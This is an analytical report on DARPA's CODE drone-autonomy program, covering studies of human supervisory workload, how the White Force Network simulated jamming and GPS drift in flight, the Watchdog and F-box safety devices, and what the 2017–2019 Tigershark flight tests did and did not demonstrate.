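After about half an hour of training, each participant did three ten-minute sessions. A button lit up every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session, to show that the software had a better plan. The participant could accept that plan, change it or keep the current one, and no new plan reached the vehicles without approval.

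For comparison, one operator ran 27 sessions, accepting every plan and adding no searches. These sessions represented the software working with almost no human guidance, although the operator still had to click the approval button.

| Measure | Result with human guidance, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
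| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement; the software alone managed 79% to 99% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People helped most with deciding where to search. The software planned each search path only four waypoints ahead because the computation grew exponentially with the length of the path, so it could keep searching nearby while a promising area across the map went unvisited. People could see the whole map and send a vehicle to that area. They had less to add to tracking, which needed fast, exact calculation that the software already did well. Destroying a target followed a fixed routine once a person had labeled it hostile, so human planning could improve it little.

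The 50% figure comes from only nine of the 31 participants. These nine reviewed the plans when prompted, as instructed, and changed about 30% of them. The other 22 ignored the prompts some or most of the time and performed significantly worse. Cummings and colleagues excluded these 22 from the figure to measure what good collaboration could add, so a commander picked at random might add much less.

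None of the nine had military experience, and the participants who had it tended to dislike uncrewed vehicles. This is a problem for CODE, because its commanders would all be military. Selection and longer training might help solve it, but half an hour of instruction did not get most people to work with the planner.

The advantage also depends on the planner. The experiment ran on a Pentium 4 desktop, and a modern planner could look much further ahead. People would then have fewer neglected areas to point out, though they might still know things about the enemy that the software did not.

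Four vehicles did not overload the nine operators, who were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance can drop sharply. However, the 44% excludes time spent only watching the screen, so it understates how much attention the job took.

### From four vehicles to two hundred

The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends mainly on how often each needs help. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention every ten minutes, one person can supervise at most 30, but if each needs it every two minutes, the limit is six. Better autonomy raises the limit by making these interventions less frequent, and breakdowns lower it.

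OFFSET provides the largest published test. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines one of its two main teams during the program's final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Raytheon BBN led the team, which included SIFT and Oregon State University. A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small ground robots and drones through a mock town, where they searched buildings and responded to simulated threats. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. According to Walker and colleagues, the most vehicles under one commander was 226.

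Adams and colleagues estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were above the threshold for overload. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. Adams said in an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the peaks lasted three to five minutes, typically under high stress, such as when strong winds disrupted the drones.

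Workload also rose while a commander was preparing a play, then fell once the vehicles had their orders. Starting a mission plan prepared before the shift did not noticeably change workload. This supports CODE's general approach of settling as much as possible before takeoff, although it measures only the commander's effort, not whether the prepared plan was still good.

The 3.2% estimate for time in overload is less reliable than its decimal place makes it look, and the true share could easily be higher. Visual workload probably mattered most in a job done in a headset, but an eye tracker would not fit inside the headset. The researchers instead used an average from a model of another supervisory task, which cannot rise when the display becomes crowded. The noise meter kept failing, so they filled most of the gaps in its data with random values based on the good readings. They also relied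 on thresholds and trained networks from earlier laboratory work.

Both commanders were developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. Their results show that an expert can do the job but provide little evidence about how a newly trained officer would perform. One person gave the orders, but others changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the computer that passed orders to the vehicles, so the figure of a hundred drones per commander excludes the rest of the crew.

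The vehicles also had an easier recognition task than CODE's aircraft would. DARPA marked people, bombs and other objects with printed tags that a camera could read reliably. A CODE commander might have to decide whether a blurred shape was a missile launcher or a bus, a decision that takes longer and has far more serious consequences.

Walker and colleagues described how the commander's work changed during a mission. At first, the commander used a few orders to send large groups to survey the town. Later, as equipment and communications failed, the commander often had to direct vehicles one at a time. The software that assigned tasks could not detect some failures, so commanders learned which vehicles were unreliable and chose working ones by hand. This lost them much of the benefit of automatic assignment. Walker and colleagues concluded that designers should probably build controls for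 individual vehicles first and add group commands as the automation improves. CODE's public example shows only group commands.

The number of vehicles can also change during a mission, as it would if a CODE team lost aircraft or borrowed some from another unit. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied this with 34 online participants. Each watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 colored drones, named the color of the one that disappeared, and rated the effort from 1 to 7.

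When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, participants tended to rate the smaller group as harder to monitor than if it had been that size all along, and after a small increase they tended to rate the larger group as easier. With changes of eight or more drones, both effects faded, but accuracy dropped after an increase and improved after a decrease. The differences were modest, and Hunt and colleagues noted that software could do most of this monitoring. The study suggests that losing one aircraft may not immediately make the commander's job easier, but it does not show how people replan a mission.

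### Workload and the lost link

Based on these studies, CODE's target of six aircraft looks reasonable as long as communications work. Researchers can use a simulator to compare displays, vary the number of aircraft and see when people start missing things, much more cheaply than with real flights.

These studies did not test the denied environment CODE was designed for. Cummings and colleagues had the operator approve every plan, and their simulated vehicles could not be destroyed. Adams and colleagues assumed that the commander had reliable, fast links to the battlefield. Individual OFFSET vehicles did lose contact among the buildings, and the commander then had to guess whether a stationary vehicle had crashed, broken down or lost its connection, but the rest of the swarm normally stayed connected.

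van Lochem, Borst and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas*, came closer by making limited communication part of the problem. They designed a display for one operator supervising several drones that could relay each other's signals, and ran a preliminary study with people using it. Working within a known radio range is still different from losing contact because an opponent starts jamming. The operator can plan around the first, but has no say in when the second happens.

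Workload is a poor measure of success after a complete loss of contact. The commander has no new reports to read and no plans to approve, so measured workload may fall just as the mission starts to go wrong. It is more useful to compare what the aircraft achieve with and without the commander. The Cummings experiment gives a rough idea of the difference. If guidance raises the number of targets found by 50%, removing it cuts the number by a third. This comparison still leaves out the obedient operator's other work, such as identifying targets and approving launches.

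DARPA did deny communications for extended periods in CODE's 2018 flights, but it published no workload measurements from them.

The commander could find reconnection harder to handle than the loss of contact. Several aircraft may reappear at once, in unexpected places, with new targets and changed tasks. The commander has to work out what happened before giving useful orders, and an order based on outdated information could undo a sensible decision the aircraft made on their own. Researchers could measure this difficulty in a simulator by cutting the link for ten minutes, restoring it, and timing how long the commander takes to describe the situation correctly.

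Researchers could also test advance approval by having commanders approve a set of rules, showing them situations in which several rules apply, and asking what the aircraft will do. Comparing their answers with the software's choices would show how well the commanders understood what they had approved. None of the experiments described here included such a test.

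## How jamming was simulated in flight

CODE's flight tests simulated jamming with software. The White Force Network, a test system built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), let each aircraft's radio and GPS receiver work normally, then deleted or altered their data before it reached the autonomy engine. Most of the public detail comes from a 2017 paper by people close to the system, Scheidt and colleagues, including Lutz, who worked at APL, and Sturim, who led CODE's flight tests.

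The flights were *live, virtual and constructive (LVC)* tests, which mix real aircraft, simulated aircraft running the real software, and computer-generated actors such as trucks and jammers. A real drone could search together with a simulated one while a computer-generated jammer blocked communication between them.

### Why the tests avoided real jammers

Scheidt and colleagues gave flight safety as the reason for not jamming GPS. The autopilot needed GPS to keep the drone on course, and a drone that can't determine its position can fly off the test range.

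A real jammer also affects other users of the same frequencies. According to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025), the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission all have approval rules for tests that interfere with GPS or communications, and test ranges have to limit the effects on nearby towns and airliners.

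Simulated jamming is also easier to repeat. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon were competing in Phase 2, and a simulated jammer can switch on at the same place and with the same range for both.

Even with unlimited permission to jam, flights could cover only a tiny share of the possible situations. If a jammer could be in any of 20 places and switch on in any of 30 minutes, there would be 600 cases. Adding a second, stronger jammer with the same choices would raise the number to 360,000, and flying each case for one hour would take 41 years without a break. These cases leave out differences in the weather, the targets and the enemy's responses to the aircraft.

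Engineers usually test an aircraft against a list of required responses. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) argues that nobody can write a complete list for an autonomous system, because it works out its responses during the mission and others then react to them. The paper proposes judging the system by how its actions affected the mission's goals. By that standard, an aircraft that leaves its search area hasn't necessarily failed, since it may have left to relay a more important report.

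Simulated jammers don't make it practical to fly every test condition, because a one-hour flight still takes an hour. The 2015 paper proposed running simulations first to find the conditions in which the system comes close to failing, then flying a careful selection of those. Computer-generated actors make the selected flights affordable and safe. Scheidt and colleagues gave the example in 2017 of testing whether a drone can avoid a student in a hang glider, which is better done without a real student.

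### The earlier system

The White Force Network extended an APL test system called Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments (TACE). TACE was meant to surround a real drone with simulated actors that the drone's software could react to, and to stop the software from doing anything dangerous. The Test Resource Management Center, a Defense Department office that oversees test ranges, paid for TACE.

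APL tested TACE on small research drones at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. The researchers wrote short scenarios meant to make the software break a safety rule, for example by entering a forbidden area, coming too close to another vehicle or banking too steeply. Scheidt and colleagues reported in 2015 that the onboard safety computer could prevent such actions, but did not give the number of attempts or failures.

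For CODE, APL added support for teams of aircraft and for contested radio conditions. *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* (D'Amico and Young, 2018, slides) lists denying communications and denying GPS as two capabilities of the White Force Network.

### Blocking messages

A simulator on the ground tracks all the real and simulated actors. When a simulated jammer is on, the network uses the jammer's transmitter power and the positions of the jammer and each receiver to determine which receivers it affects. On each aircraft, a program called the Communications Filter intercepts messages that the radio has already received. It deletes or delays those that the jammer would have disrupted and passes the rest to the autonomy engine. It also inserts messages from simulated teammates, so the engine receives them the same way it receives messages from real teammates.

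Aircraft lose contact when they enter the jammer's range and regain it when they leave. Contact can also be one-sided, because jamming affects the receiver. If only aircraft C is near the jammer, A and B still receive its reports and so have evidence that it is flying, but C receives nothing from them. A rule that treats silence as the loss of an aircraft would then make C start taking over their tasks.

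The published rule blocks every message to a receiver that is too close to the jammer, no matter how near the sender is. Under real jamming, whether a message gets through depends on how strong it is compared with the noise, and this difference matters for CODE. Suppose a jammer 10 kilometers away transmits 100 times as much power as a drone's radio. Signals weaken with the square of distance, so a message from a drone 1 kilometer away arrives as strong as the noise. If the radio can pick out messages at that level, the aircraft can still hear teammates within 1 kilometer but not a commander 40 kilometers away.

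CODE's approach relied on this difference, but under the published rule, two neighbors inside the jammer's range would lose contact with each other as well as with the commander. That would make the test harder for each aircraft alone but less useful for evaluating the group. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* mentions "software switches" for denial at the test director's workstation, which might have let staff cut off only the commander.

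### Giving the software a false position

In Phase 2, an aircraft lost GPS when it came within a set straight-line distance of the jammer. With a limit of 5 kilometers, an aircraft flying 3 kilometers higher than the jammer would lose GPS once it was within 4 kilometers horizontally. Scheidt and colleagues thought later phases might use more realistic physics.

The ground computer then calculated how far an inertial navigation system would have drifted, drawing the errors from an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. It sent the error to the aircraft by radio, and a program on board added it to the position that the autonomy engine received. The engine's position estimate steadily worsened. The autopilot kept the true GPS position throughout, so the aircraft remained under control.

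This created a new problem because the autonomy engine and the autopilot were now using different positions. Suppose the aircraft is at 0 and has to reach a target 1,000 meters to the east. The network adds 100 meters to the aircraft's position, so the autonomy engine computes that the aircraft is at 100. The engine commands the autopilot to fly to 1,000. The autopilot has true GPS, so it flies exactly to the target, and the simulated jamming has no effect.

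If an aircraft had really drifted, its instruments would read 1,000 meters when it was actually at 900, so it would miss its commanded position by 100 meters. To reproduce this, a program called the Command Filter subtracts the added error from each command before it reaches the autopilot. When the engine commands 1,000 meters, the filter sends 900, and the test aircraft misses by the same 100 meters.

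The filter matters just as much when the software corrects for the error. Suppose a teammate that still has GPS helps the aircraft discover that its readings are 100 meters too high. The autonomy engine now commands 1,100, which is correct for an aircraft with that error. Without the filter, the autopilot would fly 100 meters past the target, and a correct solution would look like a failure in the test.

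| Case | Command from the autonomy engine | Where a really drifting aircraft would end up | Test aircraft without the filter | Test aircraft with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software doesn't notice the error | 1,000 m | 900 m | 1,000 m | 900 m |
| Software notices and corrects it | 1,100 m | 1,000 m | 1,100 m | 1,000 m |

Real drift keeps growing. If the error reached 150 meters on the way, the aircraft in the top row would end up at 850 meters, so the filter has to keep adjusting the destination during the flight.

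One advantage over a desktop simulation is that the aircraft physically flies to the wrong place. Its camera then views real ground, in real light and haze, 100 meters from the location the software calculates. The testers also have a record of the aircraft's true position, so they can measure the error exactly.

### Adding and deleting targets

The network was also meant to present simulated vehicles to the aircraft as if they were real, though in 2017 this was still planned for the next version. A simulator on the ground would work out which computer-generated vehicles a real aircraft's sensor could detect, based on where the sensor was pointing, how good it was and how visible each vehicle would be. It would send their positions to the aircraft, which would add them to its list of detected real vehicles. By the February 2019 demonstration, the test team was activating virtual targets,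 according to DARPA, but its announcement did not explain how they reached the aircraft.

The planned method added a simulated vehicle after the aircraft's recognition software had run, so the engineers didn't have to draw a convincing truck into live video from a moving camera. It also meant that the simulated truck reached the autonomy engine correctly labeled. Testers therefore can't use these targets to measure how often a wrong label would mislead the team. They could add wrong labels on purpose, but they would have to guess the error rate.

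If a simulated missile destroyed a real truck, the truck would still be standing on the range and the aircraft would keep detecting it. The ground simulator would therefore send the truck's identifier to the aircraft, and the network would delete any later detection with that identifier. This works only if the recognition software gives the truck the same identifier every time. It also makes the result of an attack unrealistically clear, since a real strike leaves a wreck, or a damaged vehicle that may still work, and somebody has to decide whether to attack again.

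All this data had to arrive on time. The network was required to inject simulated sensor readings and radio events more than 50 times a second. At 50 updates a second, a drone flying at 40 meters per second travels 80 centimeters between updates. If the data were a second late, the drone would be reacting to a situation 40 meters behind it. Two aircraft with different delays would also have conflicting versions of the same event, and their plans might clash because of a fault in the test.

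A radio link could not carry a whole simulated battle to every aircraft at that rate, so APL had computers on the ground run simple models of hundreds of actors while the computer on each aircraft modeled the few nearby ones in detail. If an aircraft's sensor had a range of 1 kilometer, the ground station sent that aircraft nothing about actors farther away. The link also dropped some messages so that the others would arrive on time.

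### The Watchdog and the F-box

The tests used the RQ-23 Tigershark, a light propeller drone with its own ground pilot and control link. CODE added its own equipment to the aircraft, with a separate radio. Two devices protected the aircraft from the experimental software.

The *Watchdog*, a small onboard computer, translated CODE's commands for the autopilot. It checked every command against a list of permitted ones and blocked the rest, such as the command to terminate the aircraft.

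The *F-box* was a network switch at the only point where CODE's equipment connected to the drone's original network. It limited CODE's data traffic to keep that traffic from crowding out the messages needed for safe flight. It also monitored the link between the drone and its ground station. If that link failed for longer than a set time, the F-box disconnected CODE, and the drone followed its standard procedure for regaining contact.

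TACE's safety computer, also called the Watchdog, had more authority than CODE's. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes how it monitored the aircraft's behavior and took control from the autonomy software when the aircraft broke a safety rule. CODE's Watchdog, as Scheidt and colleagues described it, only checked whether each type of command was on a permitted list. It would allow an order to fly to a badly chosen waypoint, and the ground pilot would have to deal with it.

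TACE's version was tested at Edwards Air Force Base in California with a small hand-launched drone called the Lynx. In one of ten scenarios, two Lynxes searched for a simulated vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close to the first, so the Watchdog safety system stopped the search and sent them to separate waiting points. The engineers ran the Watchdog and the experimental autonomy software on separate processors so that a crash in the autonomy software could not disable the Watchdog.

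CODE's designers similarly put the safety equipment in separate devices, the Watchdog and the F-box, but they ran the White Force Network's onboard programs on the same computer as the contractor's software. A crash on that computer could have ended the simulated jamming without affecting the safety equipment.

### The real link stayed up

The CODE software was meant to keep aircraft working after they lost contact, but in Phase 2 the F-box stopped it from controlling any Tigershark that really lost its control link for more than a short time. The Phase 2 evidence on CODE therefore comes from simulated isolation, during which a working radio link connected the aircraft to a pilot who could take over.

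CODE's own radio also had to keep working because it carried the instructions for the simulation, including the drift that made GPS appear to fail. During a simulated blackout, messages from teammates arrived normally and the Communications Filter discarded them. Phase 2 therefore tested how the software behaved without certain messages, but never how it controlled an aircraft that nobody could reach.

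That was a reasonable choice for experimental software, and TACE's engineers made the same one at Edwards, where a lost link was one of the safety violations that triggered the Watchdog. APL seems to have been cautious about autonomy in larger drones. In their slides, D'Amico and Young expected full autonomy in the near term for the smallest class of military drones but not for Group 3 and above. Scheidt and colleagues put the Tigershark in Class 3, apparently the same category.

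Phase 3 continued to simulate denial and may have kept this arrangement. In November 2018, DARPA listed the White Force Network's ability to provide simulated threats and effects among the program's achievements, and Johns Hopkins APL reported that the network supported the February 2019 flights. The aircraft were still Tigersharks. During the final demonstration, the mission team followed them on a map from a building beside the runway, so position reports were probably reaching the ground even when communications were "offline" for the test.

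Neither organization mentioned the F-box or the separate control link in its account of Phase 3. The box and the link were probably still in use, since the aircraft were the same and more of them were in the air. But there is no public confirmation, and DARPA may have changed the rules for disconnecting CODE.

### What simulated jamming can establish

The method is good at testing decisions because the staff know when each aircraft lost its messages and how wrong its position estimate was. They can then check whether it replanned, how long that took and whether two aircraft went after the same task. In Phase 2, the network recorded the position of every CODE aircraft relative to every active jammer, to confirm that the denial had worked as intended. It also logged the aircraft's messages, waypoints and condition. Scheidt and colleagues said these records gave insight into how the two competing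 designs compared, but they didn't publish the results.

It is easier to tell from such logs what an aircraft did than why it did it. An aircraft that flew away from a target might have been avoiding a simulated missile battery or relying on an incorrect position. Determining which requires data from inside the autonomy software, and in 2015 APL was still developing tools for that.

The White Force Network also let testers use a slow aircraft in place of a fast one. DARPA said that each Tigershark had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft CODE was meant for, and that the simulated threats were scaled to match. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second crosses a 50-kilometer jamming zone in 200 seconds. A drone flying at 25 meters per second crosses a 5-kilometer zone in the same time, so its software has just as long to respond. However, inertial drift builds up over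 time, so both aircraft could be off by 500 meters after 200 seconds, which is a much more serious error in the smaller zone. The testers would have had to scale down the drift as well.

The simulation's largest omission was the behavior of radio signals. Under real jamming, a link may cut in and out for minutes before it fails. Hills can block the jammer's signal in one valley and a teammate's in the next, and a banking aircraft may turn its antenna away from both. A GPS receiver can report wrong positions before it stops reporting them, and it needs time to recover afterward. The White Force Network could delete or delay messages, but the underlying radio links still worked normally. The tests therefore could not show whether the mesh radios would have found another route, how quickly they would have reconnected, or whether the aircraft would recognize the signals that real jamming produces.

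DARPA could have tested navigation without GPS by flying aircraft that didn't use it, which requires no jammer. It did this at about the same time in another program, Fast Lightweight Autonomy, in which small drones flew through buildings and woods using cameras and inertial sensors. Scientific Systems Company, one of the CODE contractors, led one of the three teams. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) reports that the drones reached their goal in 71 of 120 runs (59%) in a mock warehouse, but in only 49 of 303 (16%) on the final course, which combined outdoor and indoor flight. They returned to the start in 23 of those 303 runs. To confirm arrivals without GPS, the researchers placed three cameras around the goal and counted a run as successful only if all three had the drone in view.

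Those rates are a poor guide to CODE's performance, because trees, doorways and changing light caused problems that an aircraft high above the ground would avoid. The comparison is more useful for understanding the test method. Crashing a small drone in the woods is cheap, whereas a Tigershark that got lost could have endangered people outside the range. But caution about flying without GPS doesn't justify withholding results, and the White Force Network's logs should have made CODE's success rates easy to calculate.

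An opponent who tries to deceive the aircraft is harder to simulate than one who transmits noise. The opponent might *spoof* GPS by transmitting false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Software that detects the loss of GPS can allow for gradual drift in an aircraft's estimated position, but a spoofed position can appear valid while it leads the aircraft away from its target. An opponent might also send false messages in a teammate's name, or leave a jammer off until the aircraft have committed to a plan.

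The White Force Network already had most of the functions engineers would have needed to deceive the aircraft. It could change a GPS position, insert a message and create a target that did not exist. The accounts of CODE's tests describe jamming, targets, threats and unspecified countermeasures, but do not mention spoofing or forged messages. A simulated opponent is also limited by its programmers' ability to devise tactics.

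### Testing against jamming in 2025 and 2026

The US military now tests drones against real jammers more openly, partly because of the war in Ukraine. In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, brought five companies to a remote range in Alaska for four days. According to Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025), DIU wanted to see whether cheap long-range drones could find, follow and hit targets while soldiers disrupted their navigation and communications.

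Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. C4ISRNET reported that several struggled at first to hold a target or follow a route, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. DIU had wanted to see failures like these, and to see whether the engineers could return the next day with something better.

Much of the Army unit's jamming equipment was more than 20 years old and made for Iraq and Afghanistan, and on the first day it had less effect than DIU had hoped. The unit improved by the end of the second day, partly because the testers shifted their attention to satellite navigation from control links, which the equipment was poorly suited to jamming. Real jamming therefore isn't necessarily a harder or more realistic test than simulated jamming, since a drone that gets through may have faced an obsolete jammer or one whose signal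 barely reached it. With the White Force Network, the staff at least knew that the messages had been lost.

It is still difficult to get access to places where jamming is allowed. DIU's first choice was Ukraine, but it could not get approval, and other countries had restrictions much like those in the United States. It chose Alaska because the jamming would disturb few people there. *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, December 2025) describes a later exercise in the state by the Army unit involved, the 11th Airborne Division, with DIU and drone companies.

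Simulated conditions remain common alongside these trials. The U.S. Army's *Army teams operationalize warfighting systems in Western corridor experiment* describes soldiers preparing in September 2025 to work with emulated poor communications at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Navy still uses substitute aircraft. The Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Patuxent River-Led Test Uses AI on BQM-177A* (2026) reports on tests of autonomy software aboard a jet-powered target drone, which let engineers move from simulation to real flight without risking a more expensive aircraft. Those tests followed an August 2025 demonstration of basic flight control and behaviors.

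The Air Force still uses TACE. Johns Hopkins APL supplied it to Autonomy Prime, a program that helps companies test autonomy software quickly and cheaply. TACE sits between the autonomy software and the vehicle's safety-critical controls, checking the software's commands and sending it the vehicle's position and speed, according to ExecutiveGov. An Air Force proving ground has also begun flying software that estimates an aircraft's position without GPS, for use when GPS is jammed or spoofed, according to Air University's *Autonomy proving ground advances with first alternative navigation flight*.

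## What the flight tests did and found

DARPA has described three series of CODE flights, one in each year from 2017 to 2019. The contractors started by checking separate functions with two live aircraft and ended by flying missions with six. In every series, the White Force Network simulated the jamming and added virtual aircraft.

| Series | Live aircraft | Virtual aircraft | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
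| China Lake, California, April–May 2017 | 2 | 4 | Obstacles, points of interest and simulated jammers |
| Yuma, Arizona, three weeks in 2018 | Up to 6 | Up to 24 | Planned and pop-up targets behind simulated air defenses |
| Yuma, Arizona, February 2019 | 6 | Up to 14, or 24 (accounts differ) | Virtual targets, threats and countermeasures in four runs |

### The Tigershark as a stand-in

The live aircraft in 2017 and 2019 were RQ-23 Tigersharks, and those in 2018 probably were too. According to Parsch (2024), in *NASC RQ-23 TigerShark*, Navmar Applied Sciences developed the drone in the early 2000s for long reconnaissance flights, and US forces used it in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2006. It has a wingspan of 6.7 meters, weighs at most 205 kilograms and carries 34 kilograms of equipment. Its 32-horsepower piston engine drives it at about 120 kilometers per hour, and it can stay up for eight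 to ten hours. Parsch warns that sources differ slightly on these figures.

DARPA said the aircraft meant to carry CODE were ten times as fast as the test aircraft, which would mean they fly at roughly the speed of sound. Most drones and cruise missiles are slower than that, so the ratio is probably approximate.

Shrinking the distances in proportion to the drone's lower speed, as with the jamming zones, keeps the pace of decisions the same. A drone flying at 30 meters per second covers 1 kilometer in 33 seconds, the same time a jet flying at 300 meters per second takes to cover 10 kilometers.

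Turning does not shrink in the same way. An aircraft that flies at speed *v* and banks at angle *φ* turns in a circle of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. Because the speed is squared, the jet needs a circle 100 times as large, although its map is only ten times as large. At a bank of 30 degrees, the drone reverses course in about 17 seconds and the jet takes nearly three minutes. A drone that has flown past a pop-up target can thus go back for it much more easily than the jet could. The testers could have corrected for this by limiting the Tigersharks to a bank of about 3 degrees, but DARPA did not say whether they did.

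Detecting targets is also harder from the jet. A truck that fills 1,000 pixels of a picture taken from 1 kilometer away fills only ten from 10 kilometers with the same camera. A lens with ten times the magnification restores the detail, but each picture then covers only as much ground as the drone's, and the jet has 100 times as much ground to search in the same time.

The effect of distance on radio is more complicated. If all distances increase tenfold, signals from other aircraft and from a jammer both arrive 100 times weaker, so the balance between them may stay the same. But the electrical noise inside a receiver does not weaken, and hills stay the same size. A link that works easily at 1 kilometer may therefore fail at 10 kilometers even without a jammer. The Tigershark was a reasonable aircraft for testing how quickly the software made decisions, but a poor one for testing the sensors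 and radios those decisions would depend on.

### China Lake, April and May 2017

Lockheed Martin and Raytheon each had two major test events at China Lake. According to Scheidt and colleagues, each contractor wrote its own test plan, with a detailed method for testing every capability the program required. This let each team suit the tests to its own design, but it may also have made the results harder to compare, because one team's tests could have been more difficult than the other's.

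The flights needed many more people than CODE was supposed to need. The Tigershark crew included a pilot, a sensor operator and a crew commander. Before each run, they brought the aircraft to the right place, altitude and speed. CODE then took over, but the crew remained responsible for safety. A test conductor ran the event, an operator controlled the White Force Network, and other staff looked after the CODE software. Scheidt and colleagues said that the software staff kept it within acceptable limits and did not constantly tune it to perform better. One person might well have directed the group's mission, but the tests did not show that one person could replace everyone else.

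*Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests* (Hoffman, 2018) reprints a January 2018 video caption in which DARPA said that both teams had flown two real and four virtual aircraft together. They had navigated without GPS, changed formation, found and engaged ground targets, and adapted to unexpected threats or the loss of friendly aircraft. The White Force Network could simulate a missile shooting down a Tigershark, so the response to a loss could be tested without crashing an aircraft.

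A month later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) described the same flights more modestly. It called their focus "basic capability software functionality verification", meaning checks that the basic functions work. The software was in its first two releases. Before the flights, engineers had tested it on the ground with the mission computer, mesh network and sensors connected to a detailed aircraft simulator.

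Ledé was similarly careful. He said the flights "exceeded their objectives to stand up the infrastructure" and showed promising progress toward the collaborative autonomy that CODE envisioned. Scheidt and colleagues concluded that Phase 2 had demonstrated the abilities aircraft need to operate effectively without communications or GPS, but they gave no scores to support this. Ledé's account is easier to believe because he had every reason to praise the flights and still described collaborative autonomy as mostly in the future.

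Scheidt and colleagues also wrote that "the system" met all the requirements derived from the test scenarios. "The system" most likely means the White Force Network rather than CODE, because the preceding sentence is about the test environment, which engineers were using for the first time to test autonomy on a drone of this class.

### Yuma, 2018

DARPA announced the next series in November 2018 but did not say when it took place. The ground and flight tests lasted three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground. Up to six live and 24 virtual aircraft acted as strike aircraft. A commander gave them objectives, and they had to navigate, search, and locate and engage targets, including pop-up targets.

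A simulated *integrated air defense system* protected the targets. Such a system connects radars, missile batteries and command posts, so a radar in one place can guide a missile fired from another. The missions were therefore much harder than avoiding obstacles at China Lake, because an aircraft that escaped one battery could still be in view of the rest of the system.

Wierzbanowski said the tests had demonstrated operation in harder scenarios, with both communications and GPS denied "for extended periods". He did not say how long, which matters because the error in inertial navigation grows over time. According to DARPA, the aircraft kept to the mission's aims without live human direction. Wierzbanowski called the behaviors building blocks for an autonomous team, which suggests he did not yet consider the team finished.

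DARPA did not report how many targets the aircraft found or hit, or how many aircraft the simulated missiles destroyed. It said that up to 30 aircraft flew together, but not how often all 30 did.

A budget document adds some detail about what the software could do by then. In DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the agency listed its achievements for fiscal 2018, which ended that September. A single commander had planned and run missions, added new objectives, changed flight restrictions and authorized attacks on simulated targets. The aircraft's new abilities included:

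- attacking targets together
- jamming
- searching with cameras and by listening for radio transmissions
- merging their reports of targets
- checking the damage after an attack

The list covers a whole year, so some of these achievements may come from flights other than the three-week series.

The list of achievements also differs slightly from what DARPA had planned. A year earlier, DARPA expected a single commander to carry out an "end-to-end mission scenario" in fiscal 2018. The list mentions only "mission scenarios", and a complex end-to-end scenario moved into the plans for fiscal 2019. The more likely explanation seems to be that the aircraft flew substantial parts of a mission in 2018 and DARPA left the complete version for the final demonstration, although budget writers may simply have changed the wording.

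### Yuma, February 2019

For that demonstration, six Tigersharks took off one by one from Yuma and flew four runs with Raytheon's software. The team activated various virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to test how well the aircraft could complete their objectives. DARPA reported that the aircraft "successfully carried out mission objectives", even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. It did not list the objectives or give a result for each run.

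DARPA and Johns Hopkins APL published different numbers of virtual aircraft for these flights. DARPA said the mission team tracked as many as 14 on its map, while Johns Hopkins APL reported 24 "synthetic team members". Both reported six live aircraft and four runs, so they were clearly describing the same event.

APL may have taken its number from DARPA's 2018 announcement, which reported 24 virtual aircraft. APL's description of how the team behaved in 2019 repeats much of that announcement almost word for word. Alternatively, APL may have counted simulated teammates that DARPA left out, such as simpler ones that did not run the full CODE software. DARPA's figure looks somewhat more reliable because it is specific to the February flights and does not match an earlier number, but neither organization has explained the difference.

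The total was therefore either about 20 or about 30 aircraft. The difference matters because the number of pairs that may need to share information or avoid each other grows faster than the number of aircraft. A group of *n* aircraft has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 aircraft form 190 pairs and 30 form 435. By DARPA's count, the software had to coordinate a much smaller group in its final demonstration than at the height of the 2018 tests.

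Under either count, only six aircraft were live. They form just 15 pairs, so at least 92% of the pairs in the largest group included a virtual aircraft. Virtual aircraft are useful for testing how the software divides tasks in a large group, but they add much less evidence about radio traffic because only the six Tigersharks had real radios.

### What the flights support

The CODE software almost certainly ran on real aircraft and exchanged data in flight. The China Lake tests alone are good evidence for this. Scheidt and colleagues' account is convincing because it describes in detail the computers, radios and connections, and the trouble the engineers had with network settings. Two competing teams flew the software, and the Yuma tests increased the number of live aircraft to six. General Atomics later flew it on the Avenger.

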